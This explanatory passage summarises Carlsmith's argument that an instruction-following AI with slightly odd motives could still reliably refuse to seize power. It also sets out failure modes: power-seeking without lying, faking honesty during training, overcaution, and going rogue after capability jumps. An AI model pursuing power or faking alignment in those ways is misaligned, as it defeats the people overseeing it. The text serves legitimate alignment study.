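Carlsmith is willing to accept that an AI that pursues long-term outcomes extremely hard will produce a nearly worthless future unless its values are exactly right. But he denies that people need to build an AI like that, rather than one that follows instructions and reliably refuses to go rogue.

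He argues that an AI of the second kind could be safe with slightly strange motives. He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. If concern for honesty stops the first AI from lying its way to power, the second will also be safe as long as the two concepts agree in the situations where it could actually take over. People trust each other on a similar basis. Bob and Sally may disagree about whether some bizarre imaginary statement counts as a lie, but someone who trusts Sally in an unusual situation need not expect Bob to cheat.

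Part of the reason is that an honest person does not usually search for the most honest action possible. They rule out dishonest options, then choose among the rest for other reasons. A concept used this way has to sort the options correctly, but it does not have to remain reliable when maximized. Even an AI that did look for the most "schmonest" action might find something odd rather than dangerous, because odd actions do not generally involve taking over the world. Carlsmith says he has seen arguments that value is fragile, but no comparable argument that slightly changing the rules an AI uses to reject dangerous actions would probably lead to catastrophe.

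This approach can still fail in several ways. An AI that refuses to lie but badly wants some long-term result may find a route to power that involves no lies. If its concern for honesty is too weak, a large enough gain will outweigh it, and if the concern is too strong, the AI may become too cautious to be useful. An AI that only pretended to be honest during training would not have the safe motive. A strange concept also makes it harder for people to predict what the AI will do in a new situation.

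Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligent AIs would constantly be in situations radically unlike their training, because greater intelligence would give them more options. Carlsmith considers this plausible but not inevitable. He suggests that developers might be able to limit increases in an AI's capabilities to times when it has no chance to go rogue, then train and test it at its new level before trusting it with anything dangerous. He is more hopeful about doing this with AIs of intermediate ability, which could then help with safety research. He still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with strange motives to turn down opportunities for power.
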